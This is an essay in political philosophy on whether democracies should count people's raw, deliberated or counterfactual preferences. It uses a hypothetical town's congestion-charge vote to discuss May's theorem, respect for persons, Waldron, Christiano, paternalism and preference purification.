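# The democratic case for counting people's current preferences as they are

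## Raw, deliberated and counterfactual preferences

Democracies settle many questions by counting what people want, but political theorists disagree about which preferences officials should count: those people have when the question comes up, or those they have, or would have, after thinking it through with good information. Those who favour counting present preferences hold that a collective decision should start from what people want now, without first asking whether they have reflected enough to deserve a say. They do not usually claim that voters are wise. Critics answer that such preferences are often uninformed or produced by whoever ran the loudest campaign. The dispute bears on referendums, elections and opinion polls, and on the newer practice of training AI models on people's ratings of the models' answers.

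In a hypothetical town of 1,000 voters, 405 vote for a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy hours, and 595 vote against it. The council also brings together a "mini-public", a random sample of 100 residents who spend a weekend reading briefing papers, questioning experts and discussing the charge. At the end, 54 of them support it. A statistician, using a model of how knowledge and opinion are related in the town, estimates that 560 of the 1,000 voters would support the charge if everyone were fully informed.

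### Three kinds of preference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that a person rates one thing above another. A resident who is "against the charge" prefers the town without it to the town with it. The three counts record three kinds of preference.

A raw preference is what a person wants now, taken as it is, whether or not she has reflected on it or knows much about it. The 405 is a count of raw preferences, so it includes both people who have studied traffic for years and people who decided in the polling booth. "Raw" describes only how the counter treats a preference.

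A deliberated preference is what a person wants after she has actually taken part in informed discussion. Only 100 people in the town have one.

A counterfactual preference is someone's estimate of what a person would want under better conditions that have not occurred. The 560 is a count of these. Philosophers have defined the better conditions in various ways. The encyclopedia quotes Richard Arneson, for whom a person's "ideally considered" preferences are those she would have after thorough deliberation, with all the pertinent information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. The encyclopedia adds that there seems to be no easy way to work these out from a person's circumstances and present preferences.

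Once the weekend is over, the deliberated preferences of the 100 participants are also their current preferences. Suppose the town votes again the following week. If the sample resembled the town at the start, 40 or 41 of its members were for the charge, so the discussion produced a net gain of 13 or 14. A second vote would then give 418 or 419 for, and the charge would still lose by more than 160 votes. A defender of raw preferences counts those changed minds like any others, but she objects to turning 54 in 100 into "540 in the town". The other 900 people have not taken part in the discussion that changed those minds, so the 540 is a counterfactual figure too. It is also a rough one, since a random sample of 100 that splits 54 to 46 is compatible with anything from about 45 to about 63 per cent support had the whole town attended.

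### What "unreflective" does not mean

Critics of raw preferences often call them unreflective, then argue as if that meant they also had four other faults. But a preference can be unreflective without having any of those faults, and vice versa.

Being uninformed is different from being unreflective. One resident has thought about the charge for weeks but wrongly believes that the revenue will go to a private operator. Her neighbour, a traffic engineer, knows every figure in the council's report but votes against the charge out of habit, as he has with every new charge. A leaflet would help her but not him, because he already knows the facts.

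Preferences are inconsistent when they don't fit together. The usual example is a person who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. More thought does not always remove the inconsistency. The encyclopedia describes a case from the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which a man wears a device with 1,001 settings, from no pain to agony. Each week he may turn it up one step, never down, for $10,000. No single step makes a noticeable difference, so each week he reasonably prefers to turn it up and take the money, yet he would eventually give up the whole fortune to be back at zero. He can understand all this clearly and still have these preferences.

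A preference is manipulated when someone else has shaped it for their own purposes by means that bypass the person's judgement. Deliberation does not rule this out, since a conscientious resident might spend a month thinking over a parking company's misleading advertisements. Many unreflective preferences come from temperament or routine and are not manipulated.

Whether a preference is selfish depends on what it is for, not on how much thought went into it. A haulier who works out exactly what a road charge will cost his firm has reflected a good deal about his own interests. A woman who votes for the charge on impulse, after walking past a primary school at rush hour, has not reflected, but she is thinking only of other people's children.

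An argument against counting ignorant votes does not by itself justify excluding manipulated ones. Similarly, a weekend of discussion might well cure ignorance, but it won't necessarily make anyone less selfish.

### What a vote expresses

Preferences are easy to confuse with choices, with well-being and with judgements about the common good.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states, though economists have largely not gone that far. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the difficulty with this definition. A polite dinner guest declines the last apple in the bowl, but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. An observer who inferred her preferences from the first choice alone would conclude that she would rather have no fruit than an apple. Voting is a choice too, and someone may cast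 a ballot to annoy the mayor or to please a spouse, so a ballot is good evidence of what the voter wants the town to do but is not the same as that preference.

Well-being is how well a person's life goes for her. Some theories define it as the satisfaction of her preferences, but they have trouble with preferences that rest on false beliefs, are self-defeating, or have nothing to do with her own life. A commuter may vote for the charge knowing that it will cost her £600 a year, because she cares about the air other people breathe, so her vote does not show that the charge is good for her. This affects a familiar utilitarian defence of majority rule, which Christian List sets out in *Social Choice Theory*. It assumes that every voter gains one unit of utility if the result matches her vote and nothing if it does not. The town then does best to refuse the charge, since 595 people get their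 way instead of 405. But the assumption gives the haulier's lost business the same weight as a pensioner's mild irritation, so the 595 votes do not show how much anyone gains.

Philosophers disagree about whether a vote expresses a preference or a judgement, which can be correct or mistaken. In Estlund, Waldron and colleagues' *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (1989), Estlund describes a "received view" on which a democratic vote expresses the voter's preferences, and a fair procedure combines them to please as many people as possible. He contrasts this with a view he finds in Rousseau, on which a voter gives her opinion about what is in the common interest. In his thesis, *The Theoretical Interpretation of Voting*, he goes further and rejects six senses of "preference" as accounts of what a democratic vote means. Rabinowicz (2011), in *Democracy*, allows for both models. Voting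 in a popular democracy, on one interpretation, combines preferences, while voting in a committee combines its members' judgements.

The choice between these readings changes what can go wrong with a vote. If votes are judgements, they can be right or wrong, and the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet applies. It concerns voters who choose independently between a right and a wrong answer, each with the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With 1,000 voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time, the chance that more than half of them are right is about 73 per cent. If each is right 49 per cent of the time, it falls to about 25 per cent. Jeremy Waldron, in his part of the exchange with Estlund and colleagues,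 stresses that the theorem also works in reverse, making a majority likely to be wrong when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, and that Condorcet himself expected large assemblies to be prejudiced on many questions. The theorem also fails if voters are answering different questions. Some of the 595 may have asked themselves whether the charge would be good for the town, and others whether it would be good for them, but their ballots would not show which.

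A vote is a choice from which officials infer a preference about what the town should do, and that preference may rest on a judgement about the common good, on private interest or on a mixture of the two. If votes are read as judgements, the 560 is appealing because it estimates what the same people would conclude from better evidence, and a defender of the 405 has to show why mistaken opinions should prevail over corrected ones. If votes are read as preferences, the 405 is easier to defend, but the task is still not trivial, since people often want a policy only because of what they believe it will do.

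### Three claims in one

People who think the 405 should settle the matter usually accept three claims. The input claim is that the town should count raw preferences, not some improved version of them. The equal-weight claim is that each person's preferences should count the same. The binding claim is that the town must then do what the count favours.

Ordinary institutions can satisfy either the claim for raw preferences or the equal-weight claim without satisfying the other. Shareholders' meetings count raw votes but weight them by the number of shares. An advisory referendum counts raw preferences and weights them equally, but the government can ignore the result. The mini-public in the town satisfied the equal-weight claim by giving each member one vote, but its members voted after deliberating. The statistician's estimate can also satisfy that claim, if every resident in the model counts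 once.

An argument for one of these claims may not support the others. The law professor Christopher Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, quotes Waldron's view that giving votes equal weight "is a way of respecting persons". That directly supports equal weight, but whether it also supports the input claim depends on whether the view that deserves respect is the one a person holds or the one she would hold if she knew more.

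The binding claim has independent support in Waldron's *Rights and Majorities* (1990), which separates a voter's reasons for supporting a proposal from an official's reasons for carrying out a decision. A voter in California might support a lower speed limit because he thinks saving lives matters more than fast cars, and still believe that the limit should legitimately stay where it is if most people in the state disagree with him. A supporter of the congestion charge can likewise think the 595 are misinformed and still accept defeat. Her reason for accepting it does not depend on the quality of their preferences, but it does depend on the town having agreed to count them, and the input claim is that the town should.

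Objections, too, can apply to only part of the democratic argument. Ferejohn (1993), in *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?*, discusses the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument against basing public decisions solely on private preferences. Sunstein would override the preferences people show as consumers in three situations: where they conflict with the public's considered collective judgements, where people have adapted their wants to unjust conditions, and where a person's choices cumulatively harm her over her lifetime. These points count against the input claim, but a reader could accept them and still support one person, one vote. Ferejohn also describes a position he calls Burkean, which holds that governments that try to reshape people's preferences will probably do it badly. This is a practical reason to leave preferences alone, but it does not by itself show that a majority's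 preferences should bind anyone. Ferejohn notes that it gives no special reason to trust the social and economic processes that shape preferences when governments stay out.

### May's theorem

The best-known formal argument for majority rule bears on these claims less than its reputation suggests. It concerns aggregation rules, that is, rules that turn many people's votes into one result. The number of possible rules is very large. Two voters who each vote yes or no can produce four combinations of votes, and a rule may answer each combination with yes, no or a tie, which already allows 81 different rules. With three voters there are 6,561. In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952), Kenneth May proved that for a choice between two options only one rule meets four simple conditions. In List's statement they are:

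- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: if voters exchange ballots with one another, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if every voter reverses her vote, the result reverses.
- Positive responsiveness: if an option is winning or tied, and some voters switch to it while the rest stay as they were, that option now wins.

The rule is majority rule. If the town splits 500 to 500 and everyone reverses her vote, neutrality requires the result to reverse. But there are still 500 votes on each side, so anonymity requires the result to stay the same. Only a tie meets both requirements. If one opponent then switches sides, making it 501 to 499, positive responsiveness requires the charge to win, and it still wins after every further switch. By neutrality the same holds for the other side, so with 595 against, the charge must fail. *An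 extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) contains a proof that also covers voters who rank the options equally. The proof assumes that the smaller camp avoids defeat, then reaches a contradiction by moving just enough voters into it to swap the sizes of the two camps.

Every other rule violates at least one condition. Giving traffic engineers three votes each violates anonymity. Requiring two thirds for the charge, with no charge as the default, violates neutrality, though this may be reasonable where there is a good case for a presumption, such as innocence in a criminal trial. A rule on which neither side wins without 600 votes violates positive responsiveness, and it would leave this town deadlocked by a margin of five. The theorem covers only two options. With three or more, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and different voting rules can pick different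 winners. Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019) needed a further condition to extend the result in *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*.

None of May's conditions concerns the quality of a preference. Universal domain comes closest, since it requires the rule to handle any combination of votes, however foolish. But it applies only to the votes the rule receives, and does not prevent anyone from informing, filtering or correcting preferences beforehand. Majority rule rejects the charge when applied to the town's ballots and passes it when applied to the statistician's 560 modelled supporters and 440 modelled opponents, and it satisfies all four conditions in both cases.

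May's theorem does not address the quality of preferences because his rules can use only how each person voted. A rule that discounted a vote because the voter had misread the proposal could not be written in his terms. Someone who thinks such information should matter will reject the setup before reaching the conditions. The theorem gives a strong reason to use majority rule to anyone who already wants to treat all voters alike and all options alike. It does not show that voters deserve equal treatment, which anonymity assumes, that raw preferences are the right thing to count, or that the town must obey the result.

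### Which count should decide

The town therefore has three figures. Under majority rule, the 405 leads to one decision, while the 54 in 100 and the 560 both lead to the opposite one. Which figure should the town use to decide whether drivers pay?

Four arguments favour the 405. The argument from respect for persons is that replacing a resident's view with the one she would hold if she knew more denies the resident herself an equal say. Anti-paternalists hold that people are entitled to run their own affairs, and to make mistakes, without officials correcting their wants for their own good. Minimalists such as the economist Joseph Schumpeter and the political scientist Adam Przeworski value elections as a peaceful way to choose and remove rulers, and votes can serve that purpose without expressing any considered popular will. Those who distrust guardians point out that anyone can recount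 405 ballots, whereas whoever has the authority to announce the 560 in effect decides the outcome.

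## Respect for persons as a reason to count actual views

The statistician's 560 includes at least 155 people who voted against the congestion charge. One of them, call her Ruth, is the resident who wrongly believes that the revenue will go to a private operator. If the council acts on the 560, it treats her as a supporter. Many democratic theorists think that this wrongs her, even if the estimate is accurate and the charge turns out well for the town. Their argument has four steps:

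- Citizens owe one another respect as people with views of their own about what their society should do.
- To respect someone in this sense is to respond to the will she has.
- Officials who act on a better will, which she does not have, are not responding to her.
- So officials must count the view she actually holds, and give it the same weight as anyone else's.

Respect in this sense is directed at a person's will, while care is directed at her well-being, as the philosopher Kalle Grill says in *Respect for what?*. The argument therefore does not assume that Ruth is a good judge of what is good for her. It does depend on the two middle steps, because the first step supports only the equal-weight claim.

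### Waldron on disagreement

Jeremy Waldron starts from the fact that people disagree about justice and still need common decisions. In *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, a chapter of *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he argues that every man and woman then has a right to take part in settling the matter on equal terms. He bases this right on his view that ordinary people can think responsibly about how their own interests relate to other people's. Anyone who believes in individual rights already credits people with that ability, he argues, and so cannot consistently treat them as unfit to make laws. Unlike Hobbes's method, in which one person's judgement stands for everybody's, majority decision respects that ability because, in words that Eisgruber quotes, it gives "equal weight to each person's view" when a group has to adopt one view as its own.

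Waldron's best argument for the town counting the views people have, rather than those they would reach by reasoning from better materials, is that better materials often leave people divided. In an article on why courts decide by bare majorities, Waldron (2014) points out that judges have legal training, read volumes of submissions, hear both sides and deliberate, and as often as not still disagree. If judges can split five to four after all that, an official who announces what citizens "really" think about a question of justice is probably just taking a side.

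This works well for the question of whether it is fair to charge drivers who live far from a bus stop, but less well for Ruth, whose mistake is about a fact that anyone can look up. Respect for her reasoning gives the council a strong reason to tell her where the money goes before she votes. If the council doesn't tell her, it is harder to argue that respect requires taking her answer at face value. A defender then has to rely on the third step, that a will she does not have is not hers, even if she could easily have come to have it.

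The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, one of Waldron's main opponents, defended the power of American courts to strike down laws that violate rights. But he grants part of this. In a passage Waldron quotes, he accepts that citizens would lose some self-government if unelected experts could overrule any law they thought unjust. This would be true even if the experts improved every law they changed, for instance by always setting fairer income taxes.

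None of this yet favours majority rule over other ways of using people's views. Waldron once argued, drawing on John Locke, that opposing votes cancel out. In the town, the 405 votes for the charge would cancel 405 of those against, leaving 190 votes unopposed, and a group should surely do what some of its members want and nobody opposes. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, reviewing *The Dignity of Legislation* in the *London Review of Books*, called this sleight of hand, because the 405 people who voted for the charge still oppose the 190. Waldron has since accepted the criticism and says that defenders of majority decision must explain why it is more respectful than tossing a coin.

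A coin toss is easy to reject because it ignores everyone's opinion. It is harder to reject a lottery in which every resident votes and the council draws one ballot at random. That rule counts raw preferences, weights them equally and gives the charge a 40.5 per cent chance. May's theorem does not exclude it, since the theorem covers only rules under which the votes alone fix the result. Respect for actual views may therefore justify counting raw preferences and weighting them equally, but the choice of majority rule needs a further argument, for example that more people's views should never make a result less certain.

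### Christiano on being seen as an equal

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues for equal votes on the ground that people must be able to see that they are being treated as equals. As Christiano (2011) summarises his book's argument in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, justice requires a society to advance its members' interests equally. But people disagree about what that involves, so they cannot tell from the laws alone whether they are being treated as equals. Ruth may think the charge is unfair to her, while her neighbour may think its absence is unfair to him. They need some other sign of equal standing that both can recognise. Christiano's answer is an equal say in making the laws, together with liberal rights and an economic minimum.

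People need this sign because their judgement is unreliable. In a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano bases the interest in being visibly equal partly on citizens' ability to recognise their own fallibility and bias. The same problem affects the 560, because a statistician with his own biases chooses which facts count as "full information" and which of Ruth's neighbours count as similar to her. Ruth can watch a clerk count her ballot, but she cannot see that she has been treated as an equal in a regression equation, and if the equation has reversed her vote she has some reason to doubt it.

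The mini-public comes closer to meeting the requirement of visibility, because everyone in the town can understand a random draw in which all residents have the same chance of a place. To rule out the 54, Christiano's defenders need the stronger claim that an equal chance of a say is no substitute for having a say. Many people believe this about elections, though few of them object to randomly chosen juries.

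Christiano says that if I disregard a democratic law, I am in effect "treating myself like a god or the others like children". The political philosopher Jason Brennan rejects this argument in *Judgments of Superiority* (2016), on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians. He calls it semiotic, meaning that it is about what an act expresses. He replies that one person may know more than another about a question, and that believing so is not an insult if it is true.

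Brennan has a good objection to any version of the respect argument that rests on insult. Neither the statistician nor Ruth's husband demeans her by thinking her mistaken. But an equal say is also a share of power, and the council would take Ruth's share by acting on the 560, however courteously it did so. Whether that loss wrongs her depends on whether she had a claim to the power. Christiano and Waldron think she did, and Brennan thinks she did not.

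### Walzer on the right to act wrongly

In *Philosophy and Democracy* (1981), the political theorist Michael Walzer bases the people's claim to rule on who they are, not on their wisdom. The people are subject to the laws, so they must also make the laws if these are to bind them as free men and women. Walzer rejects Rousseau's further condition that the people must will what is right. Hess, a critic of the article, reads Walzer as holding that it is right for the people to make the laws even when they make them wrongly.

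Hess finds two arguments for this in the article, one from pluralism and one from sovereignty. Both start by contrasting a community's laws, which come from its own history of bargaining and struggle, with a philosopher's conclusions, which leave out the particulars of any community. The same objection can be made against the 560 figure, because it describes a hypothetical town of a thousand people with identical knowledge and no history of arguing about parking.

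Walzer gives the town a stronger reason than the others do to keep a bad decision, since he does not need to say that the 595 reasoned responsibly. But the right he defends belongs to the people collectively. If the town votes by a large majority to let mini-publics settle traffic questions, his argument would seem to support following the 54, because the people have decided how to make their laws. It supports the 405 only when the people have chosen to settle the matter by a direct count. This limits what Walzer can contribute to the input claim, because he explains why outsiders may not correct the people but leaves open how the people may correct themselves.

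### Does respect respond only to the will a person has?

The second step of the argument is that respecting Ruth means responding to the will she has, but this leaves open which of her preferences make up that will. The philosopher Mikhail Valdman holds that only autonomous preferences, roughly those that are a person's own in some fuller sense than merely being in her head, can give the state a duty. On his view, the council would have no duty to respond to a preference that Ruth picked up from a slogan and never made her own.

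Health economics offers a test case for the argument from respect, because officials there already count raw preferences. In *Valuing Health*, Zameska (2019) describes how health services survey the public to put a number on illnesses. In one method the interviewer asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with a given condition. If the answer for diabetes is eight, a year with diabetes gets a weight of 0.8. Most respondents have never had the condition. Some economists defend the surveys by arguing that preferences are good evidence of well-being, and others by arguing that using people's preferences shows respect for them. Zameska rejects the second defence, arguing that respect requires deferring only to autonomous preferences and that the surveyed preferences are not autonomous, partly because people are poor at predicting how they would feel in states they have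 never experienced.

The criticism is persuasive about the surveys but less so about ballots, because it concerns a duty to satisfy preferences or be guided by them, as does Valdman's argument. A town cannot owe every voter the satisfaction of her preference, since whatever it does will frustrate either the 405 or the 595. It can owe each of them an equal part in the decision, and a person might be entitled to that even if she uses it to express a borrowed opinion. Valdman's condition would also require someone to decide which of a thousand ballots were autonomous, and the voter would have no say in that decision.

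Grill offers a less demanding answer, which he calls respect pluralism. Liberals usually write as if people know the relevant facts, have consistent preferences and act on them. Since none of this is generally true, respecting a person's will can mean several different things, and Grill thinks more than one of them matters.

One way to respect people is to respect their choices, even mistaken ones. If a vegetarian colleague accidentally picks up a beef wrap, you have good reason to stop him, but taking it off his tray and replacing it is still disrespectful in some way. If he picks one of two identical hummus wraps and you swap it for the other, the only thing lost is respect for his choice, and Grill argues that this is enough to make the swap wrong.

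On Grill's view, respecting a person includes giving weight to her preferences, even when she has made no choice and satisfying them would not benefit her. His example is a friend who comes on a hike without outdoor clothes, when you could lend her either a fashionable jacket or a windproof one. She always prefers fashionable jackets to windproof ones, and Grill thinks this gives you some reason to lend her the fashionable one. He thinks we should respect all of a person's actual preferences in proportion to their strength, whether or not she formed them by weighing reasons. He says explicitly that people who evaluate things spontaneously and people who work from principles are owed the same respect.

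Respect for persons gives us a reason to count people's actual preferences, but Grill adds that we owe greater respect to what he calls true preferences, which reflect our better informed and more coherent selves. To find them, he starts with the person's preferences that bear on the situation. If the world could not satisfy them all together, he removes the fewest and weakest needed to make the rest satisfiable. Oedipus, for example, prefers marrying Jocasta to marrying any other woman, and prefers marrying any other woman to marrying his mother. Since Jocasta is his mother, he cannot satisfy both preferences, so Grill removes the weaker one.

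The filter removes preferences but never adds any, unlike the statistician's method, which asks what Ruth would want if she knew everything relevant. Grill rejects that question because there is no end to the facts a person could know, and someone who knew them all might be very different from the person we are trying to respect. His own test leaves many errors uncorrected. For example, a man who stays indoors to avoid an imaginary storm has a true preference, since he can in fact stay indoors.

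If Ruth simply does not want to pay the charge, her preference passes the filter despite her false belief, because the town can go without a charge. But if she wants fewer cars outside her grandson's school more strongly, and only the charge would achieve this, the filter removes her opposition and leaves a will that favors the charge. Grill's theory would therefore give some support to moving her vote. It would support moving fewer votes than the statistician does, and only on the basis of what the voters already want.

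Grill also doubts there is a principled way to balance the three objects of respect. When a person's true preferences point weakly one way and all her actual preferences point strongly the other, he would follow her actual preferences. A clerk applying this to an election would have to know how strongly each of a thousand people wanted each of the things the charge affects. As an account of what we owe a colleague at lunch, respect pluralism seems to me closer to ordinary moral experience than the strict second step, which counts against the view that only the raw preference deserves respect. But if all three deserve some respect, the raw preference still counts, and it is the only one of Ruth's preferences that the clerk can record without guessing.

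### A voter who wants a minority excluded

Suppose someone now proposes to bar the town's 60 members of a small religious community from voting in local elections. Martin supports the proposal. He has read the community's own writings, debated the question for years and heard every objection. His preference is informed and considered, and a weekend with the mini-public would not change it. A rule that screened out ignorant or thoughtless preferences would exclude Ruth's vote and count Martin's.

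Ronald Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences, from *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), applies to Martin. A personal preference is for one's own enjoyment of some good or opportunity, while an external preference is about what other people should have. Dworkin was criticising utilitarian arguments that claim to treat everyone as an equal by counting everyone's preferences alike. He argued that if the count includes the wish that some group should have less, how well that group's members do depends partly on how much others like them, so they are not treated as equals.

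The distinction would also exclude people nobody wants to exclude. The woman who votes for the congestion charge for the sake of other people's children has an external preference too. Dworkin accepted that altruistic preferences like hers are external. In his example, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some residents who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. He thought that including these residents' support counted the swimmers twice. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that it counts the swimmers once and their admirers once, which seems right. And if votes are judgements about the common good, as Waldron takes them to be, voters are supposed to give opinions about what others should have.

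Dworkin thought that people need rights a majority cannot vote away because ordinary votes mix the two kinds of preference inseparably. He did not propose to sort ballots. The council can follow the same approach without examining Martin's motives, because the proposal itself would take the vote from 60 people.

Screening what people want therefore differs in practice from screening how they came to want it. In the first case an official judges the proposal and reaches the same result whoever supports it, while in the second the official has to judge the voters. The council would also owe the losers different explanations. It can tell Martin that the 60 have the same standing as he has, which is the principle that gives him a vote, but it would have to tell Ruth that she had not thought well enough for her vote to count.

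Screening content is not neutral, however. Some residents will say that a congestion charge excludes poorer drivers from the centre, and whoever draws up the list of forbidden results can make it long enough to decide most questions in advance. Christiano tries to prevent this by limiting the list to what nearly everyone can recognise as a denial of equality, namely violations of core democratic and liberal rights and of the economic minimum.

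Waldron's position makes it hard to justify protecting even a short list of rights from majority vote. Estlund, in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, finds two claims in it. One is that a fair majority procedure gives decisions their authority. The other is that every position about justice, fairness or legitimacy is open to reasonable disagreement. But the first claim is itself such a position, so it must be open to reasonable disagreement too. Nagel notes that some people still oppose women's suffrage, yet Waldron would presumably not let a majority abolish it. If Waldron can protect suffrage from a vote, Nagel asks, why not freedom of religion too? Waldron can reply that the right to vote is part of majority decision itself. He also accepts that majorities have legitimate authority only where certain other rights are secure, but he disputes that judges should have the last word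 on what those rights are.

### Counting a vote without deferring to it

Respecting a view means giving its holder a part in the decision, while deferring to it means treating it as correct or doing what it recommends. Martin's vote can therefore be counted even if his proposal fails. In Walzer's account of a democratic assembly, for example, the members who lose a vote concede only that the result is "the policy that it is right to enforce", and only for the moment.

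Christiano argues that a majority's decision can lack even that authority. Democratic decisions bind people because they publicly treat everyone as an equal. When an assembly knowingly passes a law that violates the core of someone's democratic or liberal rights, that reason for obeying it disappears and the law carries no weight at all. The political theorist Corey Brettschneider objects that a democratic decision always keeps some weight, even when a court is right to overturn it. Christiano replies with the example of a legislature that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. If a democratic majority always carried some weight, he argues, it should outweigh such a minor loss, yet the law is plainly void.

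Brettschneider could say that taking away someone's vote is never minor. But on either view, the town may count every ballot on Martin's proposal, including his, and still refuse to carry it out, even if it wins 900 to 100. Christiano adds that something is lost when a court has to block the proposal, since it would have been better for the assembly to reject it.

The limit does not apply to the congestion charge, because refusing the charge leaves every resident with the same vote and the same rights as before. The refusal may be foolish, and some of the 595 may oppose the charge because of a mistake. Someone who wants to replace the 405 with the 560 must instead justify overruling people because they are wrong.

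## Anti-paternalism and the difference between choosing and voting

Overruling people for their own good is paternalism, and many liberals object to it even when the people are wrong about what is good for them. If they are right to object when officials correct a resident's choice of lunch or pension, perhaps they should also object when officials correct her vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, one person acts paternalistically towards another if she interferes with his liberty or autonomy, without his consent, and only because she believes it will make him better off or otherwise promote his interests, values or good.

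A council that passes the congestion charge on the basis of the 560 acts without Ruth's consent, since she voted no. If she drives, it also takes some liberty from her, because she will have to pay to enter the centre. Discounting her vote is less clearly a further interference. The encyclopedia describes a father who doubts one child's judgement about money and leaves that child's share to a sibling, to spend in the first child's interests. The child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so the father does not seem to have interfered with anyone's liberty. Likewise, Ruth can complain about the discounting only if she was entitled to have her vote counted as she cast it. The condition about motive is even harder to apply, because the council might want the charge for Ruth's sake or for somebody else's.

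### The man on the bridge

John Stuart Mill gives the example of a man about to walk across a damaged bridge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, he speaks only Japanese and nobody present can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back only to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, she must let him, even if he means to kill himself. A hard paternalist thinks it can be right to stop him even then. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg took the soft view. His rule, which Arneson (1980) quotes in *Mill versus Paternalism*, lets the state prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is.

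Ruth, like the man on the bridge, lacks a relevant fact, because she does not know where the revenue would go. Soft paternalism would let the council postpone the vote while it tells her. But a soft paternalist lets the man decide once he has the facts, whereas a council that acts on the 560 never returns the decision to Ruth. It is like a passer-by who could warn the man in Japanese but carries him home without a word. The traffic engineer who votes no out of habit already has the facts, so discounting his vote for his own good because he had not reflected enough would be hard paternalism.

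A defender of the 560 might answer that no leaflet will make 1,000 people fully informed, so the council is always in the position of the passer-by who speaks no Japanese. Feinberg's rule would then permit the council to interfere only if voting on a false belief is substantially nonvoluntary. That standard seems too easy to meet, since it would also let officials cancel a large share of purchases.

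### Why it might be wrong to overrule someone who is mistaken

Mill argued that an adult usually knows her own circumstances and feelings better than officials do. Ruth knows how often she drives into town and how hard the bus steps are on her knees. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, points out that this utilitarian argument establishes only a presumption against interference, because officials sometimes do know better. The political philosopher Jonathan Quong rejects the "best judge" argument, but Sládeček (2024), in *What is wrong with anti-paternalism?*, thinks a narrower version survives, in which a person's own judgement is decisive in particular situations. Ruth's judgement about how the bus affects her knees is a good candidate for this version, but her judgement about where the revenue should go is not.

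Quong and the legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin object to paternalism on a ground that does not depend on who knows better. For Quong, a paternalist makes a negative judgement about another person's ability to advance her own interests. He therefore treats an adult as if she lacked that ability, which diminishes her moral status. If Ruth's son cancels her choir subscription because he has concluded that she would enjoy the money more, he may be right, and she may even come to agree, but he has still treated her as a child.

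*Paternalism at a Distance* reports that several writers object to this view much as Brennan objected to Christiano. They argue that acting on a well-founded judgement about someone's abilities is not wrong just because the judgement is unflattering. Shiffrin's version withstands the objection better, because on her account the son is at fault for taking over a decision that was his mother's to make, even if he thinks highly of her.

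Arneson thinks no such argument rules out hard paternalism. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he says that Feinberg made the best available case against it, and that the failure of this case shows that none can succeed. His criticism works better against an absolute ban on paternalism than against a presumption against it, since someone who simply weighs benefits and harms can agree that officials often misjudge them. It also doesn't settle Shiffrin's question of whose decision it was, which is easy to answer for a choir subscription and much harder for a congestion charge.

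### Purifying Joe's lunch

Economists have had their own version of this argument since experiments began to show how easily people's choices shift. In the standard example, a cafeteria customer called Joe chooses between cream cake and fruit. He takes whichever is displayed more prominently, and would even pay a little extra for it. Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler argue that the cafeteria's director cannot avoid influencing him, because something has to go at the front. She also cannot simply give Joe what he would have chosen without her, because his choice depends on how she lays out the counter. They conclude that she should lay it out to make her customers better off. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, adds that they should be better off "as judged by themselves".

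But if the director moves the cake to the back on Tuesday, Joe's choices favour cake on Monday and fruit on Tuesday, so she needs a judgement that he has not expressed. Sunstein and Thaler look for it in what he would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises this approach, using a term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. A purifier treats inconsistent choices as mistakes, reconstructs the preferences the person would have acted on without the mistakes, and measures the person's welfare by how far those preferences are satisfied. The statistician who arrives at the 560 does much the same to votes.

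When choices are inconsistent, it is hard to say which one was the mistake. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had just received the mug as a gift, and could sell it back, valued it at $7.12. Both groups would leave with either a mug or some money, so the gap looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

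Some economists would settle such questions by formula. Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker consider a doctor who must decide for an unconscious patient, using the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey about risky treatments. They would fit a model to the answers that allows for people weighing probabilities unevenly. Then they would remove the unevenness, so that the corrected preferences rank treatments by expected utility, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

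The economist Maurice Allais's puzzle illustrates this correction. Many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. Let u be the value of $500,000 to someone with both preferences, v the value of $2,500,000, and zero the value of nothing. Her first preference implies that u is greater than 0.1v + 0.89u, so 0.11u is greater than 0.1v. Her second implies that 0.1v is greater than 0.11u, which contradicts the first. The uneven model can accommodate her because it allows the step from 99 to 100 per cent to count for more than the step from 10 to 11. The purifiers treat this extra weight as the error to be corrected. Infante and colleagues reply that the experimenter has told her all the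 probabilities, and that nobody who has just been told a probability is 1 per cent believes it is something else. They accept that a doctor may adjust a patient's answers to reach a decision, provided she does not claim to have found the patient's hidden preferences.

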